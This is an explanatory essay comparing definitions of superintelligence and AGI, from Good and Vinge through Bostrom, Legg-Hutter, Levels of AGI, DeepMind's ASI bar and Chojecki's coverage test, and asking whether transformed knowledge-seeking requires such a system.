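# What "superintelligence" means, and whether a fundamental change in how people seek knowledge requires it

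## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what is the question about knowledge-seeking?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in almost every field of thought. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though the usual definitions would also cover biologically enhanced people or a large network of minds. Many writers borrow their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worded it in two ways, sixteen years apart.

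Forecasts and popular essays about superintelligence often include predictions about how people will find things out. One is that superintelligence will give everyone a personal interface, an AI system that picks out what that person needs from the world's information and summarises it for them, so that nobody has to search any more.

Whether the prediction is true depends on the definition of "superintelligence". If the word covers any AI that is better than most people at looking things up and summarising them, the prediction describes products already on sale. If it means an intellect well above humans at nearly everything, the prediction implies that the personal interface requires a machine that does not yet exist. That may be false, because a much weaker system might do the same job.

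### AI, AI agents and AGI

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) separates two common meanings of "AI", a research programme and a set of methods. The programme dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth and aims to build computer-based agents that can reach goals. The methods include machine learning, search and probabilistic reasoning, and engineers now use many of them well outside the programme. Most everyday talk of AI is about products built with these methods.

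An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot might explain how to compare train fares, while an agent opens the sites, compares the fares and can buy the ticket. In *Hello AI Agents* (February 2025), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen predicted that people would stop visiting websites and deal only with an agent, which would reshape content to suit each user. Nielsen therefore expects agents to provide something very close to the personal interface.

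Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, but writers disagree about which humans and which tasks. Nielsen, in *18 Predictions for 2026*, says there is no consensus definition and prefers one that requires unaided machines to do every specific task better and more cheaply than the average worker. Nielsen credits this definition to Vincent Müller and Bostrom, but the expert survey that Bostrom reported in 2014 used a weaker one, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. An expensive system that matched ordinary workers in most jobs would meet the survey's definition but not Nielsen's. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. No single person can do all of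 those tasks, so an AGI in their sense would already be more capable overall than any individual, and closer to superintelligence than the term "AGI" suggests.

Ordinary advanced AI, meaning the kind in public use in late 2026 or a modest improvement on it, ranks below both. Such systems may beat people at many tasks, but not at virtually all. They already do part of what the prediction describes. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) cites Perplexity, a search service that takes a question in plain English and composes an answer. With older search engines, users got a page of links and had to open them, skim the articles and put together an answer themselves.

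### The ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a machine more intelligent than people is older than the current term, "superintelligence". Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) places this remark at the start of the tradition, along with the work of the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine could work on designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

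The version usually cited came six years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The central passage, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

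The definition covers all intellectual activities, but the argument uses only one of them, designing machines. A system with that skill would start the intelligence explosion even if it were mediocre at conversation or history, whereas a system that was superb at finding and explaining information but poor at engineering would not. The conclusion is also about who makes discoveries, and has no direct bearing on how the results reach ordinary people, which is the subject of the prediction about personal interfaces.

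Good, who gave the field its first definition of a superhuman machine, expected a large change in how people use knowledge even without one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that machines able to redesign themselves would arrive in 1978. They would take on the hardest problems of science, urgent fields such as medicine and information retrieval would advance rapidly month by month, and human researchers might end up in a lesser role. But Good allowed that this might be wrong, and that people might have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", with a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. Good thought even these would almost certainly transform scientific research.

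The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's argument to a wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected the technology to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He thought it could come about through AI, computer networks that "wake up", biological improvements to the human brain, or links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.

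Vinge called this last approach intelligence amplification. It reverses the prediction about personal interfaces, because better access to information becomes a cause of superhuman intelligence, or even a small amount of it. In his view, each improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on is already, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If the word is used this broadly, a superb personal interface "requires" superintelligence only because the person and the interface together would be the superintelligence, which makes the claim true by definition rather than a prediction.

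### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom's first definition is narrower than Vinge's usage. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but he ruled out companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, he pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

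Bostrom's second definition comes from his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. As Erler and Müller quote it, a superintelligence is any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered this definition as tentative. He again took no position on what a superintelligence is made of or whether it is conscious, but he changed other parts of the definition.

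The human baseline became vaguer. The 1998 definition compared the machine with the best human brains. The later wording is only "humans", which could mean a typical adult, the leading specialist in each field, or a whole profession with its libraries and instruments. Bostrom probably did not intend to lower the standard, because a later chapter of the book again describes intellects that outperform "the best current human minds", in a sentence that Wilks takes as the working definition. But that sentence requires superiority across "many very general cognitive domains" rather than virtually all domains.

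Wisdom and social skill also disappeared from the wording. "Virtually all domains" may well still include them, but Bostrom warned, when discussing large groups of minds, against including every admirable quality in the idea of intelligence. A vast and well-coordinated organisation could run most kinds of business, invent most kinds of technology and still get a few of the most important things wrong. The change matters considerably for knowledge-seeking. A superintelligence in the 1998 sense would, by definition, be a very good judge of what is worth finding out, but on the later account at least one kind could answer almost any question and still judge poorly which questions matter.

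The later definition also allowed for groups, which the first had excluded. Bostrom still did not think any existing company or scientific community qualified, but he accepted that a collection of ordinary minds could if it were large enough or well enough organised.

Later writers often mix up the two versions. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane credit the 2014 book with a definition that includes the older list of creativity, social skills and wisdom. They also rightly complain that authors use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. *Superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still gave the 1997 wording when TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala last revised it in December 2024. The 2014 wording is the better standard because it compares performance, which people can at least try to measure, so "superintelligence"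 without a qualifier is best reserved for that definition.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a software copy of a human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A fast system that lacks some human intellectual abilities does not meet this definition. This answers Wilks's objection that speed cannot be enough, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent.

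A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He says that a better method of predicting which books and films people will like would not, on its own, come close to qualifying. Making such predictions is one thing a personal interface does.

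However, he measures this form against the early twenty-first century. He suggests that writing and printing may each have raised humanity's joint problem-solving ability so much that another innovation of equal effect would produce collective superintelligence today. This is circular in the same way as Vinge's usage, because any new way of sharing knowledge that had as much impact as printing would count as collective superintelligence, whatever machines were behind it.

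Quality superintelligence, the hardest form to picture, is a system that works at least as fast as a human mind and is vastly smarter. The gap is at least as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, such a system can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster than they are. Vinge had earlier made a similar distinction between "weak" superhumanity, which is only faster thinking, and a "strong" kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

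One of Bostrom's illustrations shows how easily great knowledge can be mistaken for general intelligence. He imagines a distant descendant of Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Within weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress, and Bostrom calls it at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks replies that Watson applied shallow techniques to a fixed set of documents and understood none of them. This is a sound criticism of Watson but a weaker one of the imagined successor, since Bostrom grants it real comprehension. Bostrom also assumes that the successor has roughly human problem-solving ability before it starts reading, and his conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Without that ability, a machine that had absorbed a whole library would be an extraordinary reference work, but there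 would be no reason to expect it to negotiate a treaty or design an engine.

Bostrom allows for domain-specific superintelligence, such as an "engineering superintelligence", as long as the speaker states the restriction. Erler and Müller give two chess-playing programs as examples: Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which also plays Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level. They add that an AI adviser that was better informed on moral questions than any human expert, and better at processing the information, would be superhuman in that field without being an AGI. A plainer name for all of these is narrow superhuman ability, which would also cover an AI that found and summarised information better than any librarian but did nothing else especially well.

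### The question in two parts

Knowledge-seeking includes asking a question, finding and judging sources, forming and checking an answer, and producing an answer where none exists yet. The prediction that superintelligence will transform this whole process has two parts that need to be examined separately.

A forecaster who uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 sense is predicting a system greatly superior to humans in virtually every domain. Many of those domains, such as mechanical design or reading other people's moods, have little obvious connection with finding information. If the forecaster means something less capable, such as an AGI or a very good agent, they should use a different word and probably a different date.

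The second part is that the change requires superintelligence. A machine that did nearly everything better than people could presumably also run a personal interface, so superintelligence may be sufficient for one. Whether it is necessary is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the kind of change. For example, answering a traveller's question about train fares requires very different abilities from finding a proof that no mathematician has found.

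## Which capabilities does the word presuppose, and how precisely can it be defined?

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform humans in virtually all domains and by a wide margin. Later definitions mostly keep both conditions but differ on which humans to compare the system with and how large the margin has to be. Writers also attach other qualities to the word, such as self-improvement or consciousness. A forecast that depends on one of these qualities needs a separate argument that the system would have it.

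### Breadth and a margin over humans

Superintelligence differs from narrow superhuman ability in its breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, says that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, are not artificial superintelligence (ASI) because each is superhuman in only one domain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which deals with AI and national security, defines superintelligence almost as Bostrom does, as "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". It calls AGI a much vaguer term, and points out that an AI system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

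Most definitions leave out physical work such as folding clothes. Bostrom's covers only cognitive performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says that physical skills make a system more general but are not a precondition for AGI. It does require metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help.

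*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do. The list is meant for AGI, but a superintelligence has to be at least as broad, so it would need all ten, which is far more than a machine needs to look things up.

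The margin is harder to define. A chess program that won 51 games out of 100 against the world champion would be better at chess than any human, but few people would say it greatly exceeds human players. Some later definitions drop "greatly", and under those a tiny lead is enough.

### Qualities that the word does not require

Self-improvement is probably the most common addition, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents working together. A system that became superintelligent by one of these other routes and never changed itself afterwards would still qualify. It would be able to improve AI systems, since AI research is one of the fields in which it would outdo people, but it wouldn't have to use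 that ability.

A superintelligence also doesn't need goals of its own. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines machine intelligence with a formal model in which the agent only tries to collect reward, and its surroundings determine what earns a reward. Burnell and colleagues likewise separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. But Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, says that the word will "usually imply" a set of advanced-agent properties, and several of its examples involve a machine pursuing an aim. Even so, a system that did nothing until someone gave it a task could meet Bostrom's definition if it then did almost any task far better than people.

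Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because it covers what a system can do, not how it does it, and because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious. They do not require deployment either, so a system that has shown the required abilities counts even if its owner never releases it. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. It could exist without giving everyone a better way of finding things out, since laws, costs or the owner's caution could delay access for years.

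A superintelligence does not have to be a single unified agent either. Genewein and colleagues allow for one made up of millions of copies working in parallel, much as today's language models already serve many users at once. It also does not have to know everything. They point out that physics, mathematics and missing evidence would limit any system.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter made the most general attempt at a precise definition. They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

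$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
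- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's score, is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

An environment can be any game or problem. In one example, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

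The weight halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

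The lower end of the resulting order looks sensible. An agent that acts at random scores very low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess, which is a single and fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

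The formula therefore covers breadth thoroughly, but Legg and Hutter do not know what a person would score on it. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. Without a human score, nobody can say where "superhuman" begins on this scale.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would mean checking every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that the measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it, and that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter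 argue that a definition does not need to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though they can check for only some regularities. This is a fair defence of the formula as theory, but it does not help a forecaster who needs to know whether a prediction has come true.

The choice of programming language is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, formally called the "reference machine". Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a translation program, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long text. But it can change the weights a great deal, because each added bit halves them. A 30-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

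Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For example, an environment could give zero reward for ever after the action AIXI would choose first, and full reward for ever after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that, for some reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets arbitrarily close to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

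Leike and Hutter accept that machines like these are unnatural, and a sensible choice of machine would presumably give sensible rankings. But nobody has found a good rule for deciding which machines are natural. One could require the machine to be easy to translate into a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard, as Leike points out in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

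Even with an ordinary machine, the score depends mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine the score. Much of what people most want to find out, such as how to treat a rare disease, is complicated, so an agent's ability to find it out would barely affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

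### Levels of AGI

A more practical approach is to rank AI systems against people. Morris and colleagues do this with a grid that rates systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. A Level 1 system is equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A Level 5, or "Superhuman", system "outperforms 100% of humans", according to the grid as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The narrow examples at Level 5 are AlphaFold, the board-game program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence, and the grid lists none. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Level 1 overall, though higher at short essays and simple programming.

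The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the last step large. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 of them could still outperform a system at the 99th percentile, but none could outperform a Level 5 system.

In other ways Level 5 is easier to reach than Bostrom's standard. Even a small lead over the best human is enough. A rating also describes a system's minimum performance on only "most" tasks, so a general Level 5 system could be worse than people at a sizeable minority of tasks.

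It is also hard to show that a system beats every human. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school, on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. They mention the stronger test of matching the best person in the sample on every faculty, but say the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A sample of a thousand adults would probably not include a world-class mathematician, so a system could beat all thousand and still be well short of the best human.

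Other researchers have criticised the grid itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more explanation, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects to treating generality as all or nothing, and offers five grades based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These grades would better describe, for example, an AI that was superb at every kind of research but poor at dealing with people, which is neither narrow nor fully general.

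### The Arbital scale

Arbital grades performance within a single domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all people most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all people by a significant margin.
- Optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

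A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The word "optimal" covers domains where humans can already perform about as well as possible, which Bostrom's definition allows for only by saying "virtually all". For example, two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so no machine can be much better at it than a sensible adult. The same applies to many everyday questions. If someone wants to know when the next train leaves, a superintelligence's correct answer is no better than the station clerk's.

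Arbital adds that no person or group should be able to predict which way a superintelligence's estimates will be wrong. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun, but if people can see that it tends to guess 10% too low, it should have seen that too and corrected for it. Nor should any human be able to think of a plan that would serve the system's aims better than its own plan. This is one of the few definitions that an ordinary observation could show a system does not meet. If experts in some field can reliably correct a system's answers, it is not a superintelligence in Arbital's sense. Showing that a system does meet the definition is much harder, because it could make predictable errors that nobody has found.

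The entry also warns against using the word too freely. Most safety problems that people associate with superintelligence would probably appear before it does, so supposing a superintelligence is usually enough to raise such a problem but rarely necessary. The same may well be true of changes in how people find things out.

### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI by comparison with people. They define AGI as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2 on the scale of Morris and colleagues. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's AI already is. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. They chose groups because an ASI might be a group of AIs, and they did not want the definition to depend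 on where one AI ends and the next begins.

Comparing a machine with a group of experts is difficult because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. They also require it to be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

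With 20,000 experts, the human side puts in 200,000 expert-years of work. The ASI has to produce a better result within one year, which is equivalent to more than 500 expert-years of work every day. Since "tens of thousands" could mean about 20,000 to 90,000, the total might be as high as 900,000 expert-years. Genewein and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate an informal definition, not as an exact threshold. The intended scale is that of an entire specialised research field or a very large company.

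The size of the group matters more for some tasks than for others. Genewein and colleagues compare the ASI with the best result the group could achieve, whether that comes from a team of the ideal size or from its single best member. Thousands of extra people add little when choosing a chess move, so the standard for chess is close to the best player's level. For designing an aircraft or running a clinical trial, the standard is far higher than what the best individual could achieve. The experts in this comparison would have had search engines and online encyclopedias, since both were in wide use by 2010, but not today's AI assistants.

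*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, shows why a group is much harder to beat than an individual. In its example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that heavily penalises the weaker skill, so each person alone gets only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so it gets 5 overall. An AI that scored 4 for both skills would easily beat any of these people working alone, but it would lose to the team if copies of it worked together no better than the people did.

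Imas and colleagues therefore include coordination in their definition. "Supercompetent AI" beats every human at every task in the model but does not work especially well in large groups. Their ASI also beats every human at coordination, and its output per worker keeps rising however large the organisation becomes. No human organisation achieves this, because people have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of a single AI might avoid these problems, but so far they often have not. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost track of context or checked each other's work badly.

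Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They point out that this bar might be much higher than their own, because people who work with a powerful AI may still contribute something long after it has overtaken them. They rejected the definition because it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer add any thinking, an ASI would still need them to use it for things that humans find useful and worthwhile.

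That is more a reason to dislike the name than a flaw in the definition. The definition also has advantages, since it doesn't require imagining experts from 2010, and researchers could test it on one kind of task at a time by giving the same problems to the AI alone and to the AI with a team of specialists. But the point about usefulness matters for knowledge-seeking, because even when a machine can answer any question better without help, someone still has to want to know the answer.

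They also say that an AI that matched human experts in a wide range of tasks, without surpassing them, could be called a kind of superintelligence. Such a system would rank between their AGI and their ASI, presumably because no single person is an expert in everything.

The gap between such a system and a full ASI may be smaller than it looks. If someone ran 20,000 copies of it at ten times human speed, they would do 200,000 expert-years of work in one year, as much as the human group in the example above. If the copies also cooperated as well as well-coordinated people, the collection would be close to a full ASI, even though no copy would be cleverer than a human expert. The weak point is the assumption that they could cooperate that well, given the failures that Imas and colleagues describe.

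No one will run the comparison directly, because it would require tens of thousands of people to work for ten years without anything invented since 2010. There is indirect evidence for single problems. Genewein and colleagues mention the AI runs that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Specialists had worked on that question for decades, so AI has arguably done better than a research field on this one problem. But the definition requires AI to do better on virtually all tasks, and in areas such as diplomacy or teaching there is no proof to settle who did better.

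### A threshold that researchers could measure

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to replace such thought experiments with a test. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can extract. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

The main part of level 5 is a coverage test. Researchers collect a large set of tasks and divide it into families, such as software engineering or web research. Teams of human experts and the AI attempt the same tasks under the same limits on cost and equipment, and each attempt gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For each family $F$, the AI's lead is

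$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma_\Delta(F)}$$

where $q_A$ is the AI's average score, $q_H$ is the experts' average score, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much that difference could be due to chance. The AI passes in a family if $m$ is at least 2, and it must pass in at least 95% of families. With 20 families, that means 19.

This test specifies a human baseline and a breadth, and anyone with enough money could run it. Its weakness is that an AI can pass with a small lead. Suppose a family has 100 tasks, the AI averages 0.81, the experts average 0.80, and the difference varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is then 0.005, so $m$ is 2 and the AI passes with a lead of 0.01. With 25 tasks, the standard error would be 0.01, $m$ would be 1, and the same AI would fail. The threshold therefore measures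 how sure researchers can be that the AI is ahead at all. With more tasks, an AI could pass with an even smaller lead, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a large one. Setting a minimum value for $q_A - q_H$ would fix this.

The test also has some unresolved problems. Chojecki's formal condition requires a pass in every family, which makes the additional requirement of a pass in 95% of them redundant, and a note explains that the lower figure stays only as a reminder. The comparison group may consist of the best automated systems instead of human experts, in which case a pass would not show that the AI was superhuman. The result also depends on which tasks the researchers include, since a set made up mostly of programming and web tasks could not show superiority in virtually all domains. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), partly addresses this dependence by using several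 sets of tasks for each family and counting only the AI's worst result.

Level 5 has further conditions, including self-improvement that does not slow down in most families, very good coordination, a steady rate of innovation and low costs. An AI that beat expert teams at everything but never modified itself would pass the coverage test but not reach level 5. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system will reach level 5 in a finite time, but one of the assumptions is that the AI's lead in each family keeps growing at some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold. It follows almost immediately that the lead will reach the threshold, and the theorem is no evidence that real systems will behave that way. The coverage test is the useful part for deciding whether a system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

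### The definitions compared

Shane Legg co-authored four of the works in this table, and even those four do not all use the same human baseline.

| Definition | Human baseline | Breadth | Margin | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | "Humans", not specified further | Virtually all domains of interest | Large | No test proposed |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence score | None | All computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | None, as the score is continuous | Not computable, and rankings depend on the reference machine |
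| Morris and colleagues: general AI at Level 5 | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead | Samples can give percentiles but cannot establish "100% of humans" |
| Arbital: superintelligent | Every human, and human groups for predictable errors | All cognitive domains | Significant, unless performance is already optimal | Reliable human corrections would refute it, but nothing could confirm it |
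| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Better results in a tenth of the time or less | Indirect evidence only, one problem at a time |
| Genewein and colleagues: human obsolescence (rejected) | A large group of people working with the system | General intelligence as a whole | People add virtually nothing | Possible for one kind of task at a time |
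| Genewein and colleagues: expert level across the board | Human experts | A broad set of tasks | None, as matching them is enough | Possible, with experts from each field |
| Imas and colleagues: ASI | Every individual human | All task skills in the model, plus coordination | Any lead in skills, and output per worker that rises with size | Exact in the model, but not yet measurable in real organisations |
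| Chojecki: coverage test | Teams of experts, or the best automated systems | At least 95% of the task families tested | Statistically significant, but possibly tiny | Possible once someone assembles the tasks and the experts |

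## What do forecasters mean when they date superintelligence?

Few forecasters predict when superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will arrive, probably because it would be hard to tell when it had. Most predict something easier to picture or check, such as when machines will be able to do most jobs. A small change in how the event is described can move the date by years or decades.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions an early survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who estimated when there would be an even chance of each of three achievements. The group's estimates were 2030 for passing a school exam meant for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for Nobel-level research. A headline could have given any of these dates as the group's forecast for "human-level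 AI".

### Most professions

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided familiar terms such as "AGI" and "singularity".

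The median respondent gave this a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The mean date for the 50% chance was much later, 2081, because some people chose very distant years. These figures leave out anyone who answered "never", which 28 people did for the 90% level.

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that, within a certain time after high-level machine intelligence, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Nobody in the survey gave a year for superintelligence. The 2040 date for high-level machine intelligence had only a 50% chance, so adding thirty years to it does not give a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070. For someone who gave both median answers, the chance is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%, plus a smaller amount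 for the possibility that high-level machine intelligence arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows quickly.

The question is also weaker than Bostrom's definition, because a machine that far surpassed everyone in most professions could still be poor at the rest, and at everything people do outside work. It is stricter in one respect, because it compares the machine with "every human" rather than "humans". Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the ones that most people work in.

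The results also depended on who replied. Attendees of the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median probability of superintelligence within thirty years was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and colleagues have run a larger series of surveys of AI researchers, using a more demanding definition. They count high-level machine intelligence as achieved when, in the wording of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the technology is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. This definition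 is very close to the definition of AGI that Nielsen credits to Müller and Bostrom, so Nielsen may have confused the two surveys.

The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also included a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Again, the machines must work without help, and jobs like jury service don't count.

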